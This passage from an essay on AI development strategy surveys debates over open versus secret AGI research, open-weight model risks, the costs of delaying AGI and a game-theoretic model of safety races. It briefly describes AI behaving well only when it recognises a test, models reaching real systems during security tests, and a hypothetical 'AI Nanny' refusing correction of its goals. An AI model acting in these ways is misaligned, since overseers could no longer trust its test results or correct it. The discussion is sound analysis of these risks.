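Goertzel and Pitt also preferred open development, though they called this an intuition and did not try to argue for it rigorously. They were sceptical of "self-appointed elite groups" that claim to know what is best for everyone, even if the members really are saints. They also relied on Linus's law, which holds that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." They thought closed projects rarely attract as much criticism as public code, and that outside theorists cannot find flaws in a design they have never seen.

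Goertzel and Pitt also thought a closed group gave less protection against bad people than it seemed to. Someone might subvert its leaders or take the system by force. A member might defect for money or power, or after a quarrel. History has many examples of this, so they were inclined to doubt any group that considered itself immune.

They admitted, however, that terrorists might copy an open AGI project and turn it into something very destructive. They took some comfort from the fact that terrorist groups made little use of the great deal of dangerous knowledge that was already public. They thought this was because people who join such groups usually can't turn published research into working technology. They said nobody could measure how much safety this provided, and concluded that neither approach was a complete solution.

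Both of their main points have weaknesses. Linus's law works only if skilled people look at the code. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords from a server's memory, was in the public code for two years before researchers found it in 2014. Terrorists' lack of skill may also no longer limit them once they have a capable AI, since the AI can supply that skill.

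### The case for keeping designs secret

Builders differ in how careful they are, and a published design may let the least careful build AGI first. Suppose each team able to build an AGI has a 10% chance, independently of the others, of being willing to run it without adequate safeguards. With five teams, the chance that at least one is willing is about 41%. If publication raises the number to 20, the chance rises to about 88%. The reckless teams are also likely to finish sooner, because they skip the safety work.

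Publication is also irreversible, so a team can't take its design back if someone later discovers that it is dangerous. Waiting keeps the option to publish later, which is a reason to wait whenever the danger is unclear, even for people who think openness usually does more good than harm.

The Singularity Institute did not always act on these arguments, since it had helped fund OpenCog in 2008. Hibbard took that as a hopeful sign but still found the Institute's position puzzling. It wanted strict limits on AI design, and Hibbard could not see who except governments would enforce them, yet Yudkowsky had expressed contempt for politics. Hibbard asked whether the Institute meant to build a friendly AI that would take control of the world before governments could react. If so, a secret project would be making that decision for everyone.

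Around the time the Institute became MIRI, an online discussion about scientists who had hidden dangerous discoveries turned to the Institute's own work. One participant suggested a rule for deciding when to publish. If a result carries little risk, scientists should publish it so that others can find any risks it has. If it is dangerous and many people work in the field, they should probably still reveal at least part of it, in the hope of starting a serious discussion. If it is dangerous and few people work in the field, they may want to keep it secret, since nobody else is likely to find it soon. A critic asked how likely a harmful breakthrough was in a field that interested so few people.

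The rule leads to different decisions at different times. In 2008, AGI research was a tiny field, and anyone who kept an important insight secret might have delayed others for years. Today, another company would probably have the same insight within months, so secrecy achieves much less.

The critic also accused the Institute of using the danger of such knowledge as an excuse for its "conspicuous lack of published research". The critic argued that secret projects always leak and are more likely to make mistakes because outsiders cannot correct them. The critic also thought the Institute was very unlikely to build the first AGI, so it could influence the outcome only by producing safety research worth publishing and publishing it where the likely builders would read it. The person who had started the discussion replied that secrecy was only one of several responsible choices, along with working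 on safer kinds of AI and helping to write guidelines for research.

The accusation is hard to answer because outsiders can't distinguish a group that hides good results from one that has none. It does not show that either was true of the Institute. But the critic's advice about safety research is sound, because a safety method protects nobody unless the people who build AGI know about it.

### The AGI-09 survey

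At the AGI-09 conference in Washington in March 2009, Ben Goertzel, the risk researcher Seth Baum and Goertzel's father Ted asked 21 people which kind of AGI builder they feared most. According to *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), eleven were academics, six of them doctoral students, and most of the rest worked for companies or independent research organisations. All but four were actively doing AI research.

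The questionnaire combined standard questions with follow-up questions for each person. According to Baum's *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*, the team adapted it from other researchers' earlier surveys of expert opinion. Participants estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing a third-grade school test, passing the Turing test by holding a conversation well enough to seem human, doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpassing people altogether. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives the median estimates for the Turing test as a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

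Participants estimated the probability of a "negative-to-humanity outcome" if the first AGI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the United States military, or a private company seeking profit. Their answers varied widely. Four people put the probability above 60% whoever built the AGI. Only four gave the same figure for all three builders, so most thought the builder mattered, but they disagreed about which was the most dangerous. Some worried more about what the AGI itself would do, and others about people misusing it.

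*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports the full results, which do not show whether openness is safer. The sample was tiny, and AI Impacts notes that people who attend an AGI conference are probably unusually optimistic about how soon AGI will come. The three builders also differ in aims as well as openness, so someone who feared a military AGI may have been thinking of war rather than secrecy. Respondents may also have read "negative" differently, since it could cover anything from mass unemployment to extinction.

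The survey does show that AGI researchers had no shared view for the Institute or anyone else to overturn. But several of them agreed with one part of Legg's plan. When asked how to spend money on AGI, they preferred modest grants to a variety of groups over a crash programme on a single approach.

### Bostrom separates the kinds of openness

By 2016 openness had wealthy supporters, including Elon Musk, who had just co-founded OpenAI and argued that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible. Bostrom (2016) examined this idea in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. In the acknowledgements, he thanked all three founders of DeepMind, including Legg, for comments and discussion.

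Bostrom pointed out that a developer can be open about some things and not others. He used the unqualified term "openness" to mean promptly publishing all relevant code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He considered other kinds of openness separately because their effects differ.

| What the developer reveals | Likely effects | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scientific results | Outsiders can study the best systems, but more teams come close to the lead | Mostly good in the near term; could raise the risk of catastrophe later |
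| Safety methods | Other developers can use them | Plausibly good for people alive now and for future generations |
| Goals | Outsiders can supervise what the project is trying to do | Plausibly good for both |
| Capabilities | Governments and the public can prepare, but rivals may race harder | Uncertain |

His main worry about publishing code and science was that it would make the final stage of development more competitive. Suppose a team has a working AI and needs six more months to design, build and test a way of controlling it. A team with a two-year lead can take the six months. If everyone has the same algorithms, the lead may be only a few weeks, and a team that stops will lose it to someone less careful. A team far ahead can also accept a safe version that runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one for a while, but a team in a close race may lose by doing so.

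Publication also changes who can build AI first. In a footnote, Bostrom gave a model that he called too simple to be realistic. In it, building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. After *y* years, a lone researcher has found any given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*) and all *k* ideas with probability *p*^*k*. For a group of *n* researchers who share their ideas, these probabilities are *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*) and *q*^*k*.

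If a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each of five necessary ideas, the chance of finding all five is one in 100,000. A group of ten such researchers has a 65% chance of finding each idea and about a 12% chance of finding all five, so it is nearly 12,000 times as likely to succeed. If other people have already published four of the ideas, the group is only about six and a half times as likely to find the last one. In this model, openness helps small groups enormously, which would reassure someone who fears a giant company but alarm someone who fears a reckless amateur.

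The model leaves out computing power. If AGI needs an enormous amount of it, publishing the ideas gives the advantage to whoever can afford the machines. Bostrom did not know whether ideas or hardware would be the limit, so he could not tell whether openness would weaken or strengthen existing powers.

He was not convinced that many AIs would keep one another in check, as Musk's argument requires. The AIs might not act in people's interests, and competition among humans did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet. Open code could also make the AIs more alike, so they would all share the same flaw.

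Bostrom's best argument for openness was that outsiders might correct a team's wishful thinking about the safety of its AI. A team soon learns if its AI is less capable than it hoped, because the AI fails at its tasks. It has fewer chances to learn that the AI is less safe than it hoped, so that mistake can last longer. Outsiders might also care more than the developers about safety, which benefits everyone. Bostrom noted that an exceptionally altruistic team could lose by letting in less conscientious outsiders, but that most teams will think they are exceptionally altruistic whether or not they are.

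The 2017 version of *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published in *Global Policy*, recommends partial openness, which would let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. This keeps the best of Hibbard's argument without giving everyone the code, but it is hard to apply because a safety method can also make AI more capable. For example, training language models on people's ratings of their answers made them better behaved but also much more useful, which attracted more money to the race.

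### The 2016 exchange on "Should AI Be Open?"

The founding of OpenAI also prompted the blogger Scott Alexander to write *Should AI Be Open?*, which compared a careful Dr. Good with a careless Dr. Amoral and a malicious Dr. Evil. Alexander objected that if Dr. Good publishes a design, the other two can use it. Hibbard, Goertzel and several colleagues then published an article and petition calling for transparency in AI, and critics cited Alexander's objection against them.

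Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, conceded that open source might help Dr. Evil and Dr. Amoral. But he thought they would be unable to hide, because the first human-level AI would need computing resources that only a few institutions had and would have to interact with the world to learn. Governments could therefore detect and stop secret projects, provided the public overwhelmingly opposed them. His petition was meant to help create that opposition.

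He expected a few large AIs to dominate, not the many AIs of roughly equal power that some hoped openness would produce. He reasoned that an intelligent system would earn money to buy more computers, which would make it more intelligent. He therefore thought the public had to be able to see the purpose of those AIs. Above all, he feared they would learn to steer people's opinions in ordinary conversation.

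Hibbard asked how anyone could know that Dr. Good really was good. He cited Volkswagen, which had used trade secrecy to misrepresent what its emissions software did. The example is a fair warning against taking a company's word, but outside engineers exposed Volkswagen without seeing the code, by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. Independent tests of a secret system can catch some lies, although an AI that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, much as Volkswagen's cars did.

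Four days later, Goertzel (2016) conceded more in *Transparent AGI*, accepting that it might be safer to leave a particular AGI with a chosen group than to spread knowledge of it widely. That would depend on how good the group was, how many capable but malevolent or irresponsible people there were, and how much computing power the AGI needed. It would also depend on whether the rest of the world would resent the secret enough to start a fight, and who would win it.

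Goertzel objected that the choice between open and closed development also affects what kind of AGI people build. He expected a diverse community with no product to sell to build a more robust and more beneficial AGI, because it might notice risks and possibilities that a company overlooks. In his view, an open AGI is more likely to fall into the hands of a "nasty group", while a closed one is more likely to go wrong because its makers have narrow commercial or military goals or because it provokes an arms race. He thought people should compare all these risks, and he admitted that he had no simple, decisive argument for openness.

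He also said he would change his mind if AGI depended on a small, simple trick that gave anyone who knew it a dramatic advantage. There would then be a reasonable case for keeping the trick secret, assuming one trusted the people who knew it. If AGI needed many components and years of gradual improvement, secrecy would be less valuable and would probably fail anyway, because employees change jobs and governments have spies.

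Current AI partly fits both descriptions. The basic design of today's language models is something like a simple trick, and it was never secret, since Google researchers published it in 2017 in a paper of about a dozen pages. But a leading model also requires enormous computers and years of accumulated engineering, as Goertzel expected. Much of that engineering spreads between companies after a delay.

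### OpenAI and MIRI publish less

OpenAI moved away from Musk's position within three years. In its 2018 charter, it said it expected safety and security concerns to lead it to publish less. Hibbard also praised Google DeepMind in 2016 for open-sourcing its work, but both OpenAI and Google DeepMind now keep their strongest models closed.

MIRI went further in November 2018, when Soares, then its executive director, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* explains that MIRI worried open publication could help others build a superintelligence that nobody could control. Its staff would keep most results internal unless they explicitly decided to release one, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the experiment was useful, if only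 because others could learn from its consequences.

Scientists normally publish unless they have a reason not to, but under this policy MIRI's researchers needed a reason to publish. The policy makes sense if leaking an insight could be fatal and withholding it would only slow research. But it removed the outside criticism that Hibbard and Bostrom valued, and it made MIRI's work even harder for sceptics to assess. In December 2020 MIRI reported that the research directions it had pursued in private had largely failed, and outsiders cannot tell whether critics would have noticed the problems sooner.

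### What open-weight models have shown

Developers of open-weight models publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, rather than readable source code, so Linus's law applies only weakly. Outsiders can still run experiments on the model, retrain it and examine its internals, which gives safety researchers much more freedom than using a model through a company's website.

Repairing flaws after release also works less well for AI models than for other open-source software. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source web server, the people who run it want the repair and install it. But a person who uses an AI model to break into computers has no reason to install a safer version, and nobody can recall the old one.

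Open models are now close to the best closed ones at some kinds of work. On 23 October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced K3.1 Pro in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* and promised to release the full weights by 4 November. The model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A company that keeps such abilities to itself may therefore only delay their spread by months.

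Moonshot did try to limit the danger. It removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of the company's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
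| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot succeeded by its own standard, because the full version of K3.1 Pro would have been better at hacking than DeepSeek's model and the released version is worse. But the cuts removed only a small part of the improvement over K3. Someone who wants a better hacking tool can download DeepSeek's model, or train K3.1 Pro on the kind of material Moonshot left out. When weights are open, what everyone can get depends heavily on the least careful publisher.

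The size of these models offers some protection, as Hibbard predicted. K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they need about 1,500 gigabytes of memory, and an ordinary laptop has 16 or 32. But criminals can rent the hardware or use smaller models.

Attackers are already using open models. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said attackers' costs had fallen largely because they could combine widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to a company's models. Security teams originally designed this kind of hacking software to test their own defences.

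This weakens Goertzel and Pitt's hope that bad people would lack the skill to use published technology. It does not show that open models have given attackers wholly new powers, because the agency said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that a typical attacker could already get everything the tools offered. But the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. The resellers let criminals misuse closed models too, and the agency did not say how much of the increase came from each source.

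Models can also do harm before anyone publishes them. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) writes that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests that summer. They mostly used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. Secrecy would not have prevented these incidents, which resulted from companies running the models, not from anyone releasing them.

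None of this settles what would happen with AGI, for which the stakes are much higher. According to AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), Mark Zuckerberg said in early 2024 that Meta would build AGI and "open source" it, and DeepSeek representatives announced a similar intention a year later. The article warns that any guardrails would effectively be gone once AGI was widely available, whether it was released or stolen.

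### The argument against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo once thought that openness was bad for humanity because it would intensify the race and help someone who cut corners win. He explained why he had changed his mind in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He now thought that rivals would race about as hard as they could whatever a company announced. He also argued that secrecy would mainly keep information from the public, since foreign spies would probably get it anyway. The Soviet Union, for example, found out about the atomic bomb even though the Manhattan Project had worked hard to hide it from Congress.

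Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after achieving it, and he expected the delay to grow. If a company had built AGI but not yet announced it, only a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether it was safe. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He thought the most likely result was a superhuman AI that they wrongly believed to be aligned. Even if they were right, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else, and he no longer trusted good people to resist the temptation to abuse it. Hibbard had made both points in 2008, though Kokotajlo was more worried about the first.

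Kokotajlo wanted to keep model weights away from terrorists, and he did not conclude that companies should publish them. He proposed that once a company's models reached an agreed score on certain tests, it should publish the results of its best internal models. It should also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it still used internally, so that they could look for dangerous behaviour and work on alignment. The company would publish a safety case, keep it updated and let its employees criticise it in public. He estimated that this would put ten to a thousand times more brainpower into checking the systems.

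Kokotajlo's proposals resemble the partial openness that Bostrom recommended, but Bostrom thought that revealing capabilities might make the race worse, while Kokotajlo thought that rivals would learn little they did not already know. Kokotajlo's view is more plausible if the rival is a government with good spies than if it is a small company without any. He acknowledged that some bad actors would learn about new capabilities sooner under his proposals, and said he was not confident in any particular set of policies.

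The proposals also depend on companies keeping their model weights secure. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without a government's help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. A closed project whose weights are stolen has some of the dangers of openness and few of its benefits, because a hostile state can run the model while independent safety researchers cannot examine it.

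METR's assessment of Anthropic's research was a much smaller version of this kind of oversight, and the public saw little of the evidence behind it. Under Kokotajlo's plan, thousands of outsiders could study the models and would depend less on what the company chose to show them.

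## Could AGI be delayed, and at what cost?

Everyone in the debate wanted at least some safety research finished before AGI arrived. In 2012 Muehlhauser and Salamon recommended speeding up safety research and slowing capability research, so that people would know how to build a safe superhuman AGI before they could build an arbitrary one. Their critics asked who could slow capability research and what would be lost by delaying AGI.

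### Two ways to slow research

Muehlhauser gave Hibbard two suggestions in April 2012. The first was to persuade the leading AGI researchers that safety matters. He thought that only a few people were doing the most promising work, and that they might come to see capability research as just leaving less time to solve the safety problem. Scientists had changed course for moral reasons before. Joseph Rotblat resigned from the Manhattan Project out of conscience, and Leo Szilard moved from physics to molecular biology when he realised the horror of atomic weapons. Without Einstein, somebody else would have discovered general relativity, but perhaps later. Muehlhauser thought that important AGI insights might likewise arrive years or decades later if a few key researchers changed course.

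His examples also show the limits of the idea, because the Manhattan Project still built the bomb after Rotblat left. One person's departure delays a field only if nobody else is close to the same insight.

Muehlhauser's second suggestion was that governments treat machine superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, which could make it harder to build. He saw that this might backfire, because governments that took superintelligence so seriously might start an arms race to build it first.

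Wang replied that nobody had the evidence or arguments to justify asking other researchers to slow down. He accepted that the Institute was free to promote its own kind of research and try to attract people to it, but he thought that banning research because of imaginary risks would harm humanity as much as risky research does. Muehlhauser conceded that Friendly AI looked impossible at the time and might even be an incoherent idea. He still wanted people to work on it, because it might be the only way to a good future.

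Wang thought that people who wanted to slow research needed evidence of danger, while Muehlhauser thought that builders needed to work out safety first. Neither had a general system to study, so the choice depended on whether it would be worse to delay the benefits of AGI needlessly or to launch a system that killed everyone.

Hibbard saw reasons both to speed AI up and to slow it down. He expected AI to help people overcome poverty, disease and ageing if they got the politics right, but he expected a disaster if it arrived before they had solved the technical and political problems. He resolved the dilemma by concluding that nobody could slow AI. Companies wanted to replace workers with machines, investors wanted an advantage in the markets, politicians wanted to analyse voters, and armies wanted to analyse battlefields.

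Muehlhauser agreed that these incentives made slowing AI very difficult, but not impossible. Hibbard's list shows why a worldwide halt would be hard to get, but it doesn't show that nobody could gain a few months or years. Hibbard himself had wanted governments to regulate AI after a breakthrough and require designers to satisfy regulators that their machines were safe, which would have taken time.

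### The AGI Sputnik moment

Goertzel and Pitt made the most detailed argument that governments would not ban AGI. They divided the future into the periods before and after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that would convince the public and politicians that useful human-level AGI was coming in the short or medium term. The term refers to the Soviet satellite of 1957, which made the world take space flight seriously.

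In October 2010, Ben Goertzel wrote on his blog that about 33 people could probably build an AGI toddler in five years for $25 million. He wanted an amazing demonstration, which he thought might persuade someone to fund the work. One reader was "quite glad" that Goertzel didn't have the money, because nobody had solved the problem of Friendly AI.

Goertzel and Pitt thought a ban introduced after a Sputnik moment would fail because some countries would refuse to join it. Diplomats negotiate slowly, and researchers in the middle of a breakthrough would move fast, so the countries that kept working would gain a growing advantage during the talks. Cheating would also be hard to detect, because a secret AGI project might have none of the physical effects that reveal a nuclear test from far away. If many countries broke the ban, it could be worse than no ban, because the work would move to "rogue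 nations" that cared less about ethics.

They allowed one exception, saying that governments might have time to agree on treaties if the breakthrough turned out to be largely an illusion and researchers then ran into severe technical obstacles.

Before a Sputnik moment, a ban would have to cover useful products whose danger was still speculative. Goertzel and Pitt could not imagine the American government forcing people to give up Google for a search engine like the AltaVista of 1997, or limiting the IQ of video game characters. They also asked how the government would stop a hedge fund programmer from adding better machine learning to a trading system.

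Lawmakers would also have to decide which programs were steps towards AGI. A workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had tried to devise tests for this but reached no definitive conclusion. Goertzel and Pitt struggled to find any advanced economy that had slowed a vaguely defined and widely useful technology because of speculative long-term risks. Governments had slowed nuclear power, but it was easy to define, belonged to a single industry and posed immediate risks.

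This is a strong argument against a complete ban, but a weaker one against rules for the largest projects. Such rules don't have to define AGI. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The rule is crude, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation, but officials can apply it without answering the question that the workshop's participants couldn't. Monitoring is also easier than Goertzel and Pitt expected, at least for now, because the leading developers need very large data centres.

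### Sooner, not later

Goertzel and Pitt concluded that people could not stop AGI and should try to guide it instead. Their ninth proposal was to develop advanced AGI "sooner not later", partly so that ethical theory could keep up while computers were still slow.

They also thought an early start would limit who could take part. As computing gets cheaper, people who care little about ethics can use more computing power to make up for weak ideas. If the cost of computing halves every two years, a project that needs $100 million of computing today will need about $3 million of it in ten years. Thousands of organisations could then afford research that few can afford now.

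The proposal gives up some of the total time before AGI in exchange for a slower approach at the end. This is a good trade if, as Wang thought, researchers can learn little about safety until they have early AGIs to study. But if Muehlhauser was right that much of the work could start at once, every year taken off the wait is a year of safety research lost, which makes the trade a bad one. The plan also needed the early starters to stay ahead, but companies with enormous computers overtook OpenCog, so its early start did little to slow the final approach.

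### The AI Nanny

Goertzel also considered a way to buy time by force. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, wrote that he had moved "gradually and reluctantly" towards the idea of a limited superhuman AGI that would protect people from their own technology while they worked out what to do next. His argument had five premises:

1. Nobody can practically halt the advance of technology.
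2. As technology advances, small groups can do more damage with less money and intelligence.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology around the world and prevent disasters.
4. An AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could be trusted to launch a good Singularity.
5. Permanent or very long limits on new technology are undesirable.

The Nanny would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge number of robots. Its makers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly altering its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would stop people from developing technologies that threatened its work. It would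 have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel said was arbitrary.

Goertzel disliked the idea of the Nanny, and compared it to government, which he also resented but thought necessary. Some people thought a machine with so much power would become a tyrant, but he replied that power corrupts because of human psychology, not because of a law of intelligence. Others asked what would happen if its makers specified its goals badly and it then refused to let them correct the goals. Goertzel called this a tough problem without a perfect solution. He wanted one of the Nanny's goals to be keeping an open mind about whether it had misunderstood its other goals, but he admitted that it might misunderstand that goal too.

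A machine that does not radically rewrite itself should be easier to keep on course than one that does, so the fourth premise is plausible. But the Nanny could not protect anyone from the first superhuman AGI, because it would either be that AGI or come after it. Goertzel and Pitt noticed a related problem in 2012. The same software might be used to build either a Nanny or a self-improving AGI, so a team building a Nanny could end up racing a team that had copied its code to build a self-improving AGI.

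The plan is also hard to reconcile with the first premise. Goertzel accepted that installing the Nanny would require either one group to seize power without asking everyone else or the most powerful governments to cooperate much more closely. He expected governments to cooperate more readily once they understood the danger. But governments that trusted one another enough to put a machine in charge of the world could probably also agree to limit AGI research, and a bad agreement would be much easier to undo than a bad Nanny.

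In a later journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel also considered a Nanny designed to prevent the Singularity forever, which would contradict his fifth premise.

### What a year of delay costs

People who wanted to build AGI quickly had a moral argument as well as a practical one. If AGI could cure disease and ageing, every death during a delay would count against delaying it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 60 million a year, out of a world population of some 8 billion.

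Suppose that AGI will either end all death at once or kill everyone. A one-year delay then loses 60 million lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, which is 1% of 8 billion. Counting only people now alive, a one-year delay therefore saves as many lives as it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by about 7.5 points.

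The required cut in risk is smaller if AGI saves fewer people. If AGI prevents half of all deaths, a year's delay has to reduce the risk by about 0.375 percentage points, and if it prevents a tenth, by 0.075 points. The required cut also depends on how many years AGI adds to each life. Suppose it gives everyone ten more years, and the average person has 40 years left without it. A year's delay then loses 600 million years of life, because 60 million people miss their ten years. In an extinction, 8 billion people would lose 50 years each, or 400 billion years in total. The required cut therefore falls to 0.15 percentage points.

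Delaying AGI by a year postpones the cures by a year, even if medical research and trials take another ten years after AGI arrives.

The best delay therefore depends on how quickly safety improves. The table below gives the best delay for people now alive, assuming that 0.75% of them die each year before AGI, none die after a successful launch, and a failed launch kills everyone.

| Share of the remaining risk that each year of safety work removes | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 95% |
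|---|---|---|
| Half | 4 years | 6 years |
| A tenth | 10 years | 25 years |
| A fiftieth | None | 62 years |

With a starting risk of 20%, the longest delay is justified when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very quickly, a few years are enough, and if it barely improves, waiting gains too little to justify the deaths that occur during the delay. For someone nearly as pessimistic as Yudkowsky (bottom row), even slow progress is worth decades of waiting, because they think a launch today would almost certainly be fatal. Much of the disagreement about delay is therefore about the size of the risk rather than the value of the people who die in the meantime.

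Bostrom reached similar conclusions with more detailed models. He compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a risky operation. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, their yearly death rate would permanently match that of a healthy 20-year-old, so they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching at once gives them a longer expected life than never launching if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This is true for any *x* below 97%. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

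These limits look startling because they compare launching now with never launching. When Bostrom added the option of waiting for better safety methods, the best delay was usually less than ten years, unless the risk started very high and safety improved slowly. The best delay was longer if people cared less about the distant future, since centuries of extra life then counted for less. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan was to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, which he called "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

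The comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A patient chooses a risk for themselves, but a company that launches a superintelligence imposes one on everyone, including people who would refuse it. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush, and calls such a position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He was 58 at the time, so he had more to gain from a quick cure for ageing than most people.

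Another critic, in an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, expected people to quote its conclusions as a general case for developing AGI quickly, although the calculation leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom had tried to prevent this by emphasising that the best timing overall would also depend on other important factors. In particular, he had left out future generations.

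### If future generations count

Counting future generations changes the answer enormously. A much earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), focused on them. It estimated how many people could live if an advanced civilisation settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Assuming about 10^13 stars, each able to support 10^10 people, the total is 10^23. By this estimate, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second of delay. If the inhabitants were minds simulated on computers, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

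A delay loses only the lives that could have been lived in the meantime, while extinction would lose all future lives, so the argument for speed is weaker than it first looks. Galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use them for one billion years, one percentage point of that time would be ten million years. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. On the same figures, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than one in a billion.

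This follows only for someone who thinks it is good to create more happy people and counts their lives as much as those of people now alive. Many people reject the first idea. Bostrom recognised that anyone who cares only about people who will exist anyway has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people will die of old age before the technology arrives. That person might reasonably want more speed than someone who counts every possible future life.

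Even someone who counts all future people should not wait forever, because other things could destroy humanity in the meantime. If war or engineered diseases have a 0.1% chance of doing so each year, and a safe AGI would remove that danger, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AGI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. The deaths of people now alive hardly affect this calculation, which almost entirely compares one risk of extinction with another.

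### A model of the race

These calculations assume that somebody can choose when to launch. If several teams are racing, each may launch earlier than any of them would like. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked out how far competition might push teams to neglect safety.

In their model, *n* teams try to build the first AI. Each team has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It also chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

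A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. If the maximum ability, μ, is large, teams usually differ so much in ability that cutting safety rarely changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that no team knows any team's ability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing to a rival, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, so its expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal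 when *s* = μ/(*en*). The teams choose this level of safety, or complete safety if the formula gives 1 or more.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. With maximum enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
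| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

In this example, adding teams makes a disaster more likely, regardless of what the teams know. Each team has a smaller chance of winning with its precautions in place, so it has less to lose by dropping some of them. Less enmity between teams makes a disaster much less likely. With five teams that know nothing, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

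Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's abilities. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks with safety, because it is unlikely to win otherwise. When everyone's ability is public, the leader bases its precautions on its lead over the second team. Suppose that lead is 0.3 and enmity between the teams is at its maximum. The leader will choose a safety level of only 0.3, because at any higher level the second team could win by giving up all its precautions. The leader then wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster.

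Adding teams can reduce the danger. When each team knows only its own ability, only weak teams take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. If skill matters a lot (μ = 6) and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2.1% to 0.5%.

The exact percentages mean little, since nobody can measure enmity or μ. The model also assumes that teams judge the danger correctly, while Yudkowsky's main complaint was that builders underestimate it. But the model shows how teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought the real situation was close to the first row of the table, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which methods would work. AI companies now publish their models' test scores and watch one another closely, which moves them towards the last row. This is a drawback to weigh against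 the benefits of openness about capabilities, which Kokotajlo wanted.

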